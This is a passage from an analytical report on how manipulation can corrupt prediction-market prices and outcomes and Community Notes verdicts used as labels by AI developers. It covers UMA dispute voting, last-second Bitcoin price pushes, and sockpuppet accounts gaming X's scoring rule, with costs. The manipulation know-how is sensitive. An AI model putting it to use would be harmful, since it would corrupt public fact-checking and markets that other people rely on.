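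PredictIt's limit of $850 per trader in each contract prevented bets as large as the French trader's, but it also stopped well-informed traders from outweighing the partisans. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%. Those figures come from only 239 people, and the politics of most of the other traders are unknown. Partisan loyalty did not explain all the trading, since people who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought more Trump shares than similar traders did. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as the donors insuring themselves against a result they feared.

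### Concentrated money and inflated volume

On Polymarket, too, a small minority does most of the trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) analysed about 1.14 billion trades by 3.1 million wallets, the accounts that hold users' money, up to August 2026. The most active 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. Trading may be even more concentrated among people than among wallets, because one person can own many wallets, as the French trader did.

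Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also looked for partisanship among large bettors. They took wallets that had bet only on Trump or only on Harris in September 2024 and compared what else each group traded in October, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical spending patterns to 1 for no overlap. The two groups differed by 0.07 among the biggest buyers, who had spent at least $2,788 on the election, and by 0.28 among the smallest, who had spent at most $1.09.

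The researchers had expected this pattern, reasoning that bias costs more as bets grow. But when measured by money spent, the contrast could easily be due to chance. It was statistically significant only in measures that counted each wallet equally or ignored the amounts. The study also doesn't test whether the election bets themselves were biased. A rich partisan could spread money over sports and cryptocurrency much as everyone else does and still bet on the presidency out of loyalty.

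Trading volume can be misleading because of wash trading, which means trading with oneself or a confederate to make a market look busier than it is. It is a modern relative of New York's wash bets. If one person sells $100 of shares from one wallet to another, no money really changes hands, but the exchange's volume rises by $100. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues count both the buyer's and the seller's side of every trade, so their participation figure would rise by $200. Their totals measure gross trading, and some of the concentration they found could come from people passing shares between their own wallets.

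Wash bets had little effect on the odds in Rhode and Strumpf's data, but fake volume could do more harm to AI developers, who use volume to decide which prices to trust. Levy, for example, chose Polymarket's busiest questions. A manipulator who wanted a question in such a set could inflate its volume, then move its price while few real traders were betting against the change. High volume is therefore weaker evidence that a market resists manipulation than the amount of money independent traders are ready to bet near the current price.

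### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first major American elections since prediction markets became mainstream. A week before the vote, The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reported that hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake and that live odds had spread through news coverage and social media. Experts warned that people with an interest in the result might take extreme measures to sway the markets, and feared that voters would trust the odds too much and blame fraud if the results differed. PBS News' *2026's elections could test how skyrocketing trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) reported officials' worry that confidence in elections would suffer if Americans came to think bettors were influencing the outcome.

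Manipulating a market is more rewarding when many people see its odds. In 2004, the TradeSports attacker needed a newspaper to report the price crash, whereas a candidate's supporters can now push a price that news sites display automatically. This doesn't make the price easier to move, and wider attention may also attract traders who correct it.

Midterms are a better test of market accuracy than a presidential election because they include hundreds of separate races. But most of these races are hardly in doubt, and the close ones tend to swing together, so they provide much less evidence than hundreds of close, independent races would. Midterms also divide traders' attention and money among many small markets.

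Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House races six days before the 2024 election, and they attracted only $236,000 in total. Kalshi's forecasts scored 0.241, barely better than answering 50% every time, while FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on the same races (lower is better). Crane and Strumpf caution that the sample is too small to tell whether low trading or chance explains Kalshi's poor score. Nobody has shown that anyone manipulated these markets, but it would have been cheap to try. The average district attracted less than $10,000, about half of what the TradeSports attacker spent in three minutes.

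## Interference with how bets are settled

A developer who scores forecasts against outcomes instead of market prices avoids the problem of prices that are briefly wrong. But someone still has to declare what happened, and traders with money at stake have a reason to influence that declaration or the event itself.

A wrongly declared outcome can also do more damage than a wrong price. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score should be 0.0025, but it becomes 0.9025 if the platform declares that the event did happen. Across the superforecasters' 57 ForecastBench questions, one such error would worsen their average score by about 0.016, nearly as much as their whole lead over the market. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment would cancel the loss if the market had also stood at 5%, but the forecaster would still lose ground to a less accurate rival who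 had said 15%. The rival should have scored 0.02 worse on that question and would instead score 0.18 better.

### How Polymarket declares an outcome

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the terms of the bet. Polymarket has used an outside system called UMA since 2022. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) and Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, describe how it works:

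1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, a deposit that they lose if the answer turns out to be wrong.
2. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the proposal by posting a bond too. If nobody does so within a set period, often two hours, the proposal becomes the official outcome.
3. A first challenge can reset the question, so that someone has to propose an answer again.
4. A later challenge can send the question to holders of UMA's digital token. Each holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have committed to voting. Votes stay secret until everyone has voted, and a decision takes two to four days. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

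Most bets never get past the second step. Polymarket's $3.6 billion market on the 2024 presidential election depended on the Associated Press, Fox and NBC all calling the race. According to Fortune (2024), it settled at about 11 a.m. the next day, after a short delay because someone first had to propose the result. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals in Polymarket's records, about 1%. Many disputes are routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the challenges it studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early.

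The penalty for losing voters, which is meant to keep them honest, rewards voting with the majority. A voter who believes the answer is "yes" but expects most tokens to go to "no" does best by voting "no". The penalty encourages truthful votes only if voters expect each other to be truthful.

UMA's other protection is the price of its tokens. Buying enough of them to control a vote is supposed to cost more than anyone could gain from a false result. Liu and colleagues object that this cost has no fixed relation to the money at stake in a particular bet. A corrupt voter may lose money if the scandal lowers the token's price, but that loss doesn't grow with the amount won on the bet, and none of it goes to the traders who were cheated.

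Suppose the true answer to a question has become obvious, so shares in the wrong answer sell for 2 cents. A voter who can find enough sellers buys a million of them for $20,000. If the vote settles on the wrong answer, the shares pay $1 million. A voter who owned $5 million of tokens and lost 10% of their value in the resulting scandal would still be $480,000 ahead. Someone who already holds tokens doesn't have to buy a majority, but does risk a fall in the value of those tokens.

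### The minerals deal and the suit

In March 2025, Polymarket traders had about $7 million staked on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. There was no qualifying agreement, but someone proposed settling the bet as "yes". After someone else challenged the proposal, the token holders voted for "yes". Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to one large holder, who reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

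A quarter of the vote is not a majority, so other voters must also have chosen "yes". Some may have misread the rules, and others may have joined the side they expected to win. Polymarket had already clarified that it was too early for a "yes". It later acknowledged that the result contradicted this clarification but refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". Any dataset that copies Polymarket's official outcomes therefore records an agreement that did not exist.

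The dispute over Volodymyr Zelenskyy's clothes is much less clear. Traders bet on whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit before July 2025. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the first answer was "yes", but the final answer, after nine days and several disputes, was "no". Losing traders accused large token holders of manipulation. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, replied that there was no evidence of it, and The Defiant found no proof either.

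Either answer was reasonable. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but most people would not think of it as one. In May, UMA voters had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. A forecaster who knew this had good reason to bet on "no", whatever the expert thought. A model trained on such outcomes learns partly to predict how UMA's voters interpret a question.

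This bias can also affect prices. More than 57% of the suit market's $242 million total volume came in the last six days, after the deadline had passed. By then, traders were mostly betting on how token holders would vote, so anyone who downloaded the price that week got an estimate of the vote's outcome.

### Voters who have bet on the answer

In May 2026, several news organisations used public blockchain records to check whether UMA's voters had bets of their own. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct stake in the result.

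Barron's (2026) found a much higher share. In a random sample of 50 questions that UMA votes had settled over four months, 36 (72%) had at least one voter with a live bet on the answer. In all 36 cases, these voters chose the answer that would pay them. Sampling error can't explain the gap between 20% and 72%. The two analyses probably covered different periods or matched voters to bets in different ways.

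That agreement does not prove that anyone voted dishonestly. A trader who sincerely believes the answer is "no" will buy "no" shares and vote "no". But if voters often put accuracy ahead of profit, at least a few should have voted against their own bets, and no one in the sample did.

One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them, and defended the practice. The voting group UMA.rocks had removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, since people who trade a market have usually read its rules more closely than outsiders have. But UMA can do little about these conflicts of interest while its voters are anonymous volunteers.

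Voting power is also concentrated in a few wallets. A Bloomberg analysis covered more than 6,400 addresses that had voted on Polymarket disputes over three years. According to Coinlive's summary, nine wallets held nearly half the voting power and were almost always on the winning side. Chepkova reports that the *Journal* found the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. Some of these wallets may share an owner.

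The large wallets' record of winning is harder to interpret, because they may have decided the results or simply voted for the right answer, which is obvious in many disputes. Either way, if wallets with half the votes agree on a false answer, they need very few other votes to make it official.

### Replies and rule changes

On its website, Polymarket calls UMA's token holders "an impartial arbiter", but its terms of use, quoted in *Strange Judges*, disclaim responsibility for disputes over outcomes. The company's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said that improvements are coming. Chepkova notes that outsourcing these decisions also helped Polymarket argue that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of American regulators. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the settlement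 process is open to manipulation.

A newer version of UMA's system can limit who may propose answers, which should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes. Nechepurenko also cautions that the current documentation doesn't establish whether the limit applied to every earlier question. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, paused the voting reforms it had promised, according to CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that Polymarket was testing a rebuilt platform with "modular oracles" in October 2026. This could presumably make it easier to replace UMA for some questions.

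Polymarket's most common remedy is to clarify the wording of a question after it has opened. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of which came before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifications can prevent disputes, but AI developers whose dataset contains only the original question may penalize a model for not following a rule it was never given. Token holders can also ignore a clarification, as they did in the minerals vote.

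### Changing what the source reports

A bet's terms usually specify the source that will settle it, such as an official website, a price feed or "a consensus of credible reporting". A trader who can change what that source reports doesn't need to rig a vote. In the 2024 election market, that would have meant getting three national news organisations to call the race wrongly. But a single local reporter's article might settle a bet on whether a missile hit a particular town, and a trader could gain more by pressing that reporter for a correction than by trading.

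Price feeds are the best-measured case. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays out if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. It settled automatically on a reference price that Chainlink, an oracle service, compiles from many exchanges. A trader could buy "up" shares and then, in the last few seconds, buy enough Bitcoin to lift the price to its starting level or higher. The price doesn't have to move far, because in half of all windows Bitcoin moves by less than 0.07%.

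*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* looked for such pushes in 16,073 of these contracts, up to 8 April. For each contract, the researchers measured net buying or selling in the last ten seconds on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange. They divided this amount by the typical amount in earlier ten-second periods of the same window, and classed the highest tenth of contracts as manipulated. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million for the contracts classed as manipulated and $68,000 for the rest.

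This method would flag a tenth of contracts even if nobody had manipulated them, so the case for manipulation depends on other evidence. After the contract launched, trading in the final seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The surge was nearly four times as large when the bet was still close to even, which is when pushing the price is most likely to decide the outcome. Within ten seconds after settlement, about a quarter of the final price move in these close contracts had reversed, which suggests that much of the trading did not reflect real news.

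The table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a late burst of trading in its favour. The last two columns cover the period after Polymarket changed the settlement rule in August.

| Market's estimate for the favourite | Underdog's wins, February–April: no burst | With a burst | Underdog's wins, August–October: no burst | With a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
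| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 3% |

The spring figures alone don't establish intent. A large burst of buying helps "up" shares whatever the buyer's motive, so some upsets would have followed ordinary trades or real news. The researchers considered whether market makers were hedging by trading Bitcoin to offset the risk of their Polymarket positions. They rejected this explanation partly because market makers stood to lose about $1,400 per contract on average, which is too little to justify a $1.7 million trade.

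The rule change is stronger evidence of manipulation. From 14 August, the five-minute contract settled on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds instead of a single price, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. Bursts large enough to meet the earlier definition became less common, and they no longer helped the underdog. The extra surge in close contracts also disappeared. Ordinary Bitcoin traders, unlike manipulators, would have had little reason to respond to a new Polymarket rule. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

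Longer contracts were also much less affected. Fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts raised trading in the final seconds by only 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin usually moves far enough from its starting price that a small push seldom changes the result.

The financial estimate is less certain than the effect on outcomes. The researchers attribute $8.2 million in winnings to 821 wallets, which roughly broke even on all other five-minute contracts. But they selected wallets that had taken part in at least five manipulated contracts and gained at least $2,000 from them, and some of the roughly 243,000 wallets would meet those criteria by luck. The same problem affects a follow-up on 921 wallets that had won before the August change. Their average combined profit per manipulated contract fell from $3,168 to $6, but traders whose past winnings came from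 luck tend to do worse later even if the rules stay the same.

### How many labels are exposed

About 1% of Polymarket proposals are disputed, compared with about 1.5% across UMA as a whole. A random set of 1,000 settled Polymarket questions should therefore include roughly ten disputes. Between two and seven of those might involve a voter with a bet on the answer, depending on whether the *Journal*'s or Barron's figure is more accurate. The number of false labels should be smaller, since voters with a bet are often right and many disputes only correct a premature proposal.

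Undisputed answers can also be wrong, and the dispute rate doesn't measure these errors. A small market may have nobody watching it during the two hours when a challenge is possible, and a trader with $10 at stake has little reason to post a bond.

The risk is higher in the big markets that developers tend to prefer. Bloomberg found that disputes become more common as trading volume rises. About 230 contracts went into dispute in April 2026. Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026) puts their combined volume at more than $1 billion, an average of over $4 million each. A developer who trained on the outcomes of Polymarket's 512 busiest questions, the kind of set Levy used, would probably get more than the five disputes that a 1% rate implies. The total is also rising, with more than 1,150 disputes in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

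Questions about war and diplomacy combine large bets with ambiguous wording. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A question about who won a football match leaves voters much less room for interpretation. Clear wording does not prevent manipulation if one person controls the event. For example, Polymarket has taken bets on how often Elon Musk posts on X, which he can change at will.

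Short-term price contracts don't appear in the dispute figures because a data feed settles them without a vote. The spring figures for five-minute Bitcoin contracts imply about 280 more upsets than usual among contracts where a late burst favoured the underdog, or 1.8% of all the contracts. The labels are accurate in the narrow sense that the reference price did finish where recorded. But a new contract opens every five minutes, or 288 a day, so a developer who collected every settled question on the platform could get thousands of these contracts.

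## Simulated attacks on the Community Notes scoring rule

Whether a note appears on Community Notes depends on people's ratings and a formula, with no price for traders to correct and no event to settle a disagreement. X publishes the code and releases the ratings after 48 hours, so researchers can add simulated raters to a copy of the system to see what changes. Their simulations suggest that one-sided support rarely gets a note published, but that accounts that falsely appear to disagree with each other can do so easily, and stopping a good note looks even easier.

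### How the rule scores a note

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the rule counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula X uses to model each rating:

predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global average reflects how generous ratings are overall, and leniency reflects how generous a particular rater is. The rater factor places the rater on the main axis of disagreement, which usually corresponds to political orientation. X's program infers this factor from past ratings, without asking raters about their politics, so two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up at opposite ends. The note factor measures how strongly a note appeals to raters at one end of the axis. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms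 don't explain.

The program looks for the values that best fit all the ratings at once. It does this every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). A note qualifies for display if its intercept reaches 0.40, its note factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

If the raters' own numbers are already known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rating is a point, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is the note intercept. If raters at −0.4 give a 1 and raters at +0.4 give a 0, the line slopes downwards and the intercept is 0.5. If both groups give a 1, the line is flat and the intercept is 1.

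This picture leaves out the averages and the regularisation. The global average and a typical rater's leniency are both about 0.17, and the rule subtracts both before fitting the line. A "helpful" rating then counts as 0.66 and a "not helpful" rating as −0.34, so the two intercepts in the example fall to 0.16 and 0.66.

Regularisation is a penalty on large values, which stops a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. Laprevotte calculates that its effect on the intercept is like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. The penalty on the intercept is also five times the penalty on the note factor, so when support could reflect either quality or a shared viewpoint, the rule tends to attribute it to the viewpoint.

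The table applies these penalties to a note that every rater calls helpful. It assumes that the raters have average leniency, that they are all at −0.4 or +0.4, and that their own numbers stay fixed.

| Who rates the note helpful | Note intercept |
|---|---|
| 20 raters at +0.4 | 0.29 |
| 25 raters at +0.4 | 0.31 |
| Any number of raters at +0.4 | Below 0.37 |
| 7 raters at +0.4 and 7 at −0.4 | 0.40 |
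| 20 raters at +0.4 and 5 at −0.4 | 0.45 |

Fourteen supporters split evenly between the two sides could get this note published, but a thousand from one side could not. If twenty people from one side have rated it helpful, five more from that side raise its score by about 0.01, while five from the other side raise it by 0.15.

Fitting a line also means that, in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If raters at −0.5 rate a note 1 and a more extreme rater at −1 rates it 0, a line through those points reaches a height of 2 at zero, before averages and penalties. Selvam and colleagues call this effect arguably undesirable. Laprevotte points out that a favourable rating can also lower a note's score.

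Most notes are never rated helpful. In January 2025, 7.9% were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and the rest still needed more ratings. X locks a note's status after two weeks.

### When many raters mark down good notes

Researchers can't use real ratings to measure how often the rule makes mistakes, because there is no agreed list of the notes that deserve to appear. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore invented notes whose true helpfulness they knew. They generated ratings from the rule's formula, with some noise, and ran X's code on those ratings.

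When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the rule withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. Real raters see far fewer notes, so the main simulations used 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and the average rater rated less than 1% of the notes. In these simulations, the rule withheld more than 40% of helpful notes even though every rater was honest, and more than 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. Elsewhere in the paper, Truong and colleagues give 30–40% for the mildest conditions.

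Many of these errors may involve notes close to the publication threshold. A note with a true intercept of 0.41 counts as wrongly withheld if the rule estimates 0.39, and regularisation is designed to hold notes back until they have enough ratings. In the baseline simulation, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that should have been published. With honest raters, then, the main problem is that good notes go unpublished.

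Truong and colleagues next added "bad raters", who rated honestly except on notes that deserved to be published, where they swapped "helpful" and "not helpful". These raters did not coordinate. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and always swapped their ratings on such notes, the rule published only unhelpful notes. If they swapped only about 70% of the time, the same result required more than 20% of raters. These thresholds are approximate because the researchers ran only one simulated dataset for each combination of bad-rater share and swapping frequency.

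X tries to filter out unreliable raters by dropping anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. Truong and colleagues blame the collapse on this filter. When bad raters make up less than about 12% of all raters, it catches most of them, but above that they change so many verdicts that their ratings start to look reliable. However, the paper's supplementary tests gave much the same error rates with the filter switched off, so its failure can't be the whole explanation.

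Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the rule starts to treat the split between honest and bad raters as the main axis of disagreement. It would then discount honest raters' support for good notes as the product of a shared viewpoint.

A political group would probably prefer to suppress only the other side's notes. In simulations of this strategy, the collapse required about 20% of raters, and the rule then withheld every helpful note on the targeted side while treating the other side's notes as before. When honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Training data taken from the published notes would then contain a normal-looking set of corrections for one side and almost none for the other.

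X had about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, so 12% of them would be about 138,000 people and 20% about 230,000. Creating that many accounts would be a huge undertaking, although a large partisan movement might supply the people. But these percentages are based on the assumption that bad raters choose notes at random. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so if 20% of raters were bad, about 18 of those ratings would be hostile, and a much smaller group could deliver that many to a note of its choice.

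Truong and colleagues also chose the bad raters at random, whereas a real partisan group would come mostly from one end of the axis. The rule should discount some of that group's opposition as a shared viewpoint, so the group might need more members than the simulations suggest.

### Small groups aimed at chosen notes

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, tested concentrated attacks by adding false ratings to 45 million real ones from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They created 100 groups of attackers, with each group drawn from one side of the axis. Every member gave the lowest rating to a set of high-scoring notes from the other side that each already had at least 200 ratings.

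With ten attackers per group (0.2% of all raters), the targets' scores typically moved by about 0.3 standard deviations, and with 80 per group (1.9%), by nearly 0.6. Goyal and colleagues measured changes in scores, not how many notes would have disappeared. Their version of the rule also penalised every term equally, unlike X's, so the effect on the live system could differ in size.

In Laprevotte's simulations, a single established account suppressed 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the existing system. Five accounts working together got only 4.0% of their targets published. A note scoring just above the publication threshold of 0.40 can be suppressed by a small drop in its score, whereas most unpublished notes need a larger increase and support from both sides.

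A suppressed note may also have little chance of recovering. Laprevotte looked at real notes whose ratings were good enough to qualify but still too few. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after their first day, and 69% none after three days. Ordinary users don't see a withheld note, so they can't notice that it is missing.

### Accounts that falsely appear to disagree

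To get a poor note published, a manipulator needs support that seems to come from both sides. Selvam and colleagues, at Stanford and X, studied whether one person's accounts could provide it. A rater's factor depends entirely on past ratings, so accounts under common control can look like people with opposing views. In a simulation, 100 such accounts had factors spread between −0.4 and +0.4. When these accounts agree about a note, the rule counts their agreement as support from both sides.

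The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old, because their status could still change. For each note, they estimated how many added ratings it would take to lift the intercept above 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

| Notes with an intercept below | False accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | False accounts between −1 and +1 |
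|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished on this measure) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues found that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median could be lifted over the threshold this way, assuming that false accounts can reach positions as extreme as any real user's. Within the range that the simulated accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. A better combination of ratings might need fewer of them, though, because the researchers added ratings one at a time, choosing the most effective at each step.

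Fewer than ten ratings could not lift any note that raters had already judged unhelpful. An accurate note can also score below the median, at 0.2 for example, because few people have rated it or because one side dislikes it. The 10.7% therefore measures how many verdicts a manipulator could change, and the share of those notes that were false is unknown.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack costs about $30 a note. Each account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each rating takes about five cents of labour. Ten accounts for a month and ten ratings therefore cost about $30.50.

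This estimate leaves out some of the preparation. X requires accounts to be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and keeping ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180. The simulated accounts had also cast 100 earlier ratings each, and casting that many from ten accounts would add $50 at the same wage. The first note might therefore cost about $230. Later notes would be cheaper, because the manipulator could reuse the accounts until X detected them.

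One false verdict would make little difference to an AI model trained on the 145,000 notes rated helpful by January 2025. But many organisations could afford to pay $30 a note to change the verdicts on a few hundred notes about one company or politician. If note-writing models were trained on predicted ratings, as Li and colleagues propose, the false accounts could also distort the reward model's predictions of what people on each side find helpful.

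### Rechecking scores with sampled contributors

The attack works only if the false accounts can choose which note to rate. X now makes the attack harder with what Selvam and colleagues call population sample filtering. It asks a sample of contributors to rate particular notes, then recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not show the note.

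Fake accounts can influence the second score only if X happens to ask them for a rating. If X asked 1% of eligible contributors about each note, a manipulator who wanted ten ratings in the sample would need about 1,000 accounts. The monthly phone bill would rise from $30 to $3,000.

The 1% rate is an illustration, and how much harder the filter makes manipulation depends on how X applies it. If X allows a large gap between the two scores, a manipulator may not need ten ratings in the sample. If few sampled contributors respond, the second score will be unreliable. Selvam and colleagues support the filter with this calculation but don't report testing it against their own attack.

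The sampled ratings also provide a check on what X publishes. Laprevotte examined notes created between November 2025 and August 2026 that had at least three sampled ratings of "helpful" or "not helpful". For the notes X published, 90.8% of those ratings were "helpful". If a large share of published notes resulted from false agreement, sampled contributors should have rated them lower. The evidence is partly circular, though, because the filter is designed to remove notes on which the sample disagrees with everyone else. Contributors are also volunteers, and their views may differ from those of other X users.

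The filter can block a note that has suspicious support, but it cannot restore a good note that a hostile group has marked down.

### X's other safeguards

Truong et al. and Selvam et al. both simulated attacks on the core formula. The live system also uses other checks, which Selvam et al. describe.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Correlated-rater detection | Drops ratings from accounts with suspiciously similar patterns, or recalculates scores without them |
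| Activity check | Recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and makes notes that then score too low wait for more ratings |
| Minimum support | Requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the axis |
| Stabilisation period | Holds a newly approved note back to gather more ratings |
| Status inertia | Keeps a displayed note up until its score falls slightly further, in some cases to below 0.39 |
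| Complaint tags | Raises the threshold to 0.50 if many raters report problems such as missing sources |

The minimum-support rule would do little against accounts that already appear to come from both sides. Correlated-rater detection is a more direct defence because it can pick up accounts that keep supporting the same notes. It should therefore make a large campaign harder to carry out than a single attack, although a patient manipulator could use more accounts and reuse each one less often.

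X strengthened this detection in May 2025, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). Social Media Today quotes X as saying that it stops suspicious ratings from "contributing to notes achieving helpful status". The outlet took this to include coordinated attempts to vote notes down, but X's sentence covers only notes gaining helpful status. Like population sampling, the measure as X describes it protects more clearly against bad notes being published than against good notes being suppressed.

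Truong and colleagues switched off most of these safeguards. osome-iu's *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*, the guide to their simulation code, says they kept only the core model and disabled the check for raters who choose similar posts, along with models that look for abuse, careless notes and verdicts likely to be reversed. Some of these checks need the text of notes or raters' complaint tags, which the simulated data did not contain. The 12% and 20% thresholds therefore describe the core rule, and the full system might withstand more. It is less clear that detection would help against the 12% who acted independently, because they had no shared list of targets.

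In November 2025, X also added a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them. Neither study's results cover this change, because Selvam and colleagues used data from January 2025 and Truong and colleagues used code from June 2025.

Selvam and colleagues also held everyone else's ratings fixed. On the real site, a newly displayed note attracts attention, and other contributors may vote it down again. An AI developer who copies a note's status in its first hours could therefore record a false verdict that X later reverses. Waiting until the status locks after two weeks allows time for correction. Later ratings are less likely to help a suppressed note, because it doesn't get the same attention.

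Four of the seven researchers on Selvam and colleagues' paper work on Community Notes for X's parent company, xAI, and the first author previously interned on the team. These ties gave the researchers the chance to deploy a defence before publishing the attack. They also had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of their own product, which makes the 10.7% figure more credible. Their claim that X's safeguards would make attacks much more expensive deserves more caution, because it rests on reasoning rather than a simulation of the complete system. Outsiders can at least examine the public code and data.

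Researchers can't test Meta's Community Notes in the same way, because Meta uses the same core method but doesn't release its data or its version of the algorithm. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised the company not to introduce Community Notes in countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks. It warned that agreement between raters may no longer be a reliable guide to accuracy where someone can direct large numbers of accounts.

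## How Community Notes raters behave in practice

X's public ratings show how people use Community Notes in practice, which simulated attacks on the scoring rule cannot. Raters strongly favour notes from their own political side, and a small minority of raters supply most of the ratings. In one large dataset, 30% of the notes that X displayed later disappeared. The records contain timestamps and anonymous account numbers but don't show why people rated as they did, so researchers can measure this behaviour much more easily than they can tell how much of it is manipulation.

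### Party loyalty in the ratings

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats rated 83% of other Democrats' notes as helpful, but only 43% of Republicans' notes. Republicans rated 87% of other Republicans' notes as helpful, but only 26% of Democrats' notes. Differences in quality can't fully explain these gaps, because better notes from one side should have earned higher ratings from both. Many raters may still have been sincere, since people who disagree about politics often disagree about which posts are misleading.

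Participants also preferred to fact-check their opponents' posts. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's post as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's post as a Republican's. Rand pointed out that this need not be harmful, because the two sides could police each other's false claims.

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people, up to December 2025. The busiest fifth of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The paper also scored each rater by which party their ratings favoured on posts by known Democrats and Republicans. The most active tenth split most sharply into two camps and leaned Republican overall.

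This score partly reflects whose posts raters choose. Someone who rates only notes on Republicans' posts, and correctly finds them all helpful, gets the most extreme Democratic score without treating anyone unfairly. As raters rate more notes, the number of different authors they cover levels off at about 430, compared with 970 when Nudo and colleagues shuffled the authors at random, so raters do choose narrowly.

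The researchers then reran X's rule without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their status. This does not mean that the ten worked together or rated badly. Some of the notes were presumably so close to the threshold that any small change in the data would have removed them. The rerun also let old notes change status, whereas X locks them after two weeks. Removing the 10,000 most active raters had a larger effect, especially on "not helpful" verdicts. Only 69% of the notes with that verdict in either run had it in both. Those 10,000 people are about 0.8% of all raters, although the paper gives a figure a hundred times smaller.

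### Raters who try to match the verdict

In September 2022, X introduced a score called Rating Impact. It rises when a person's rating matches the final verdict on a note and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, so a rater who wants to write has a reason to predict the verdict instead of giving an honest opinion.

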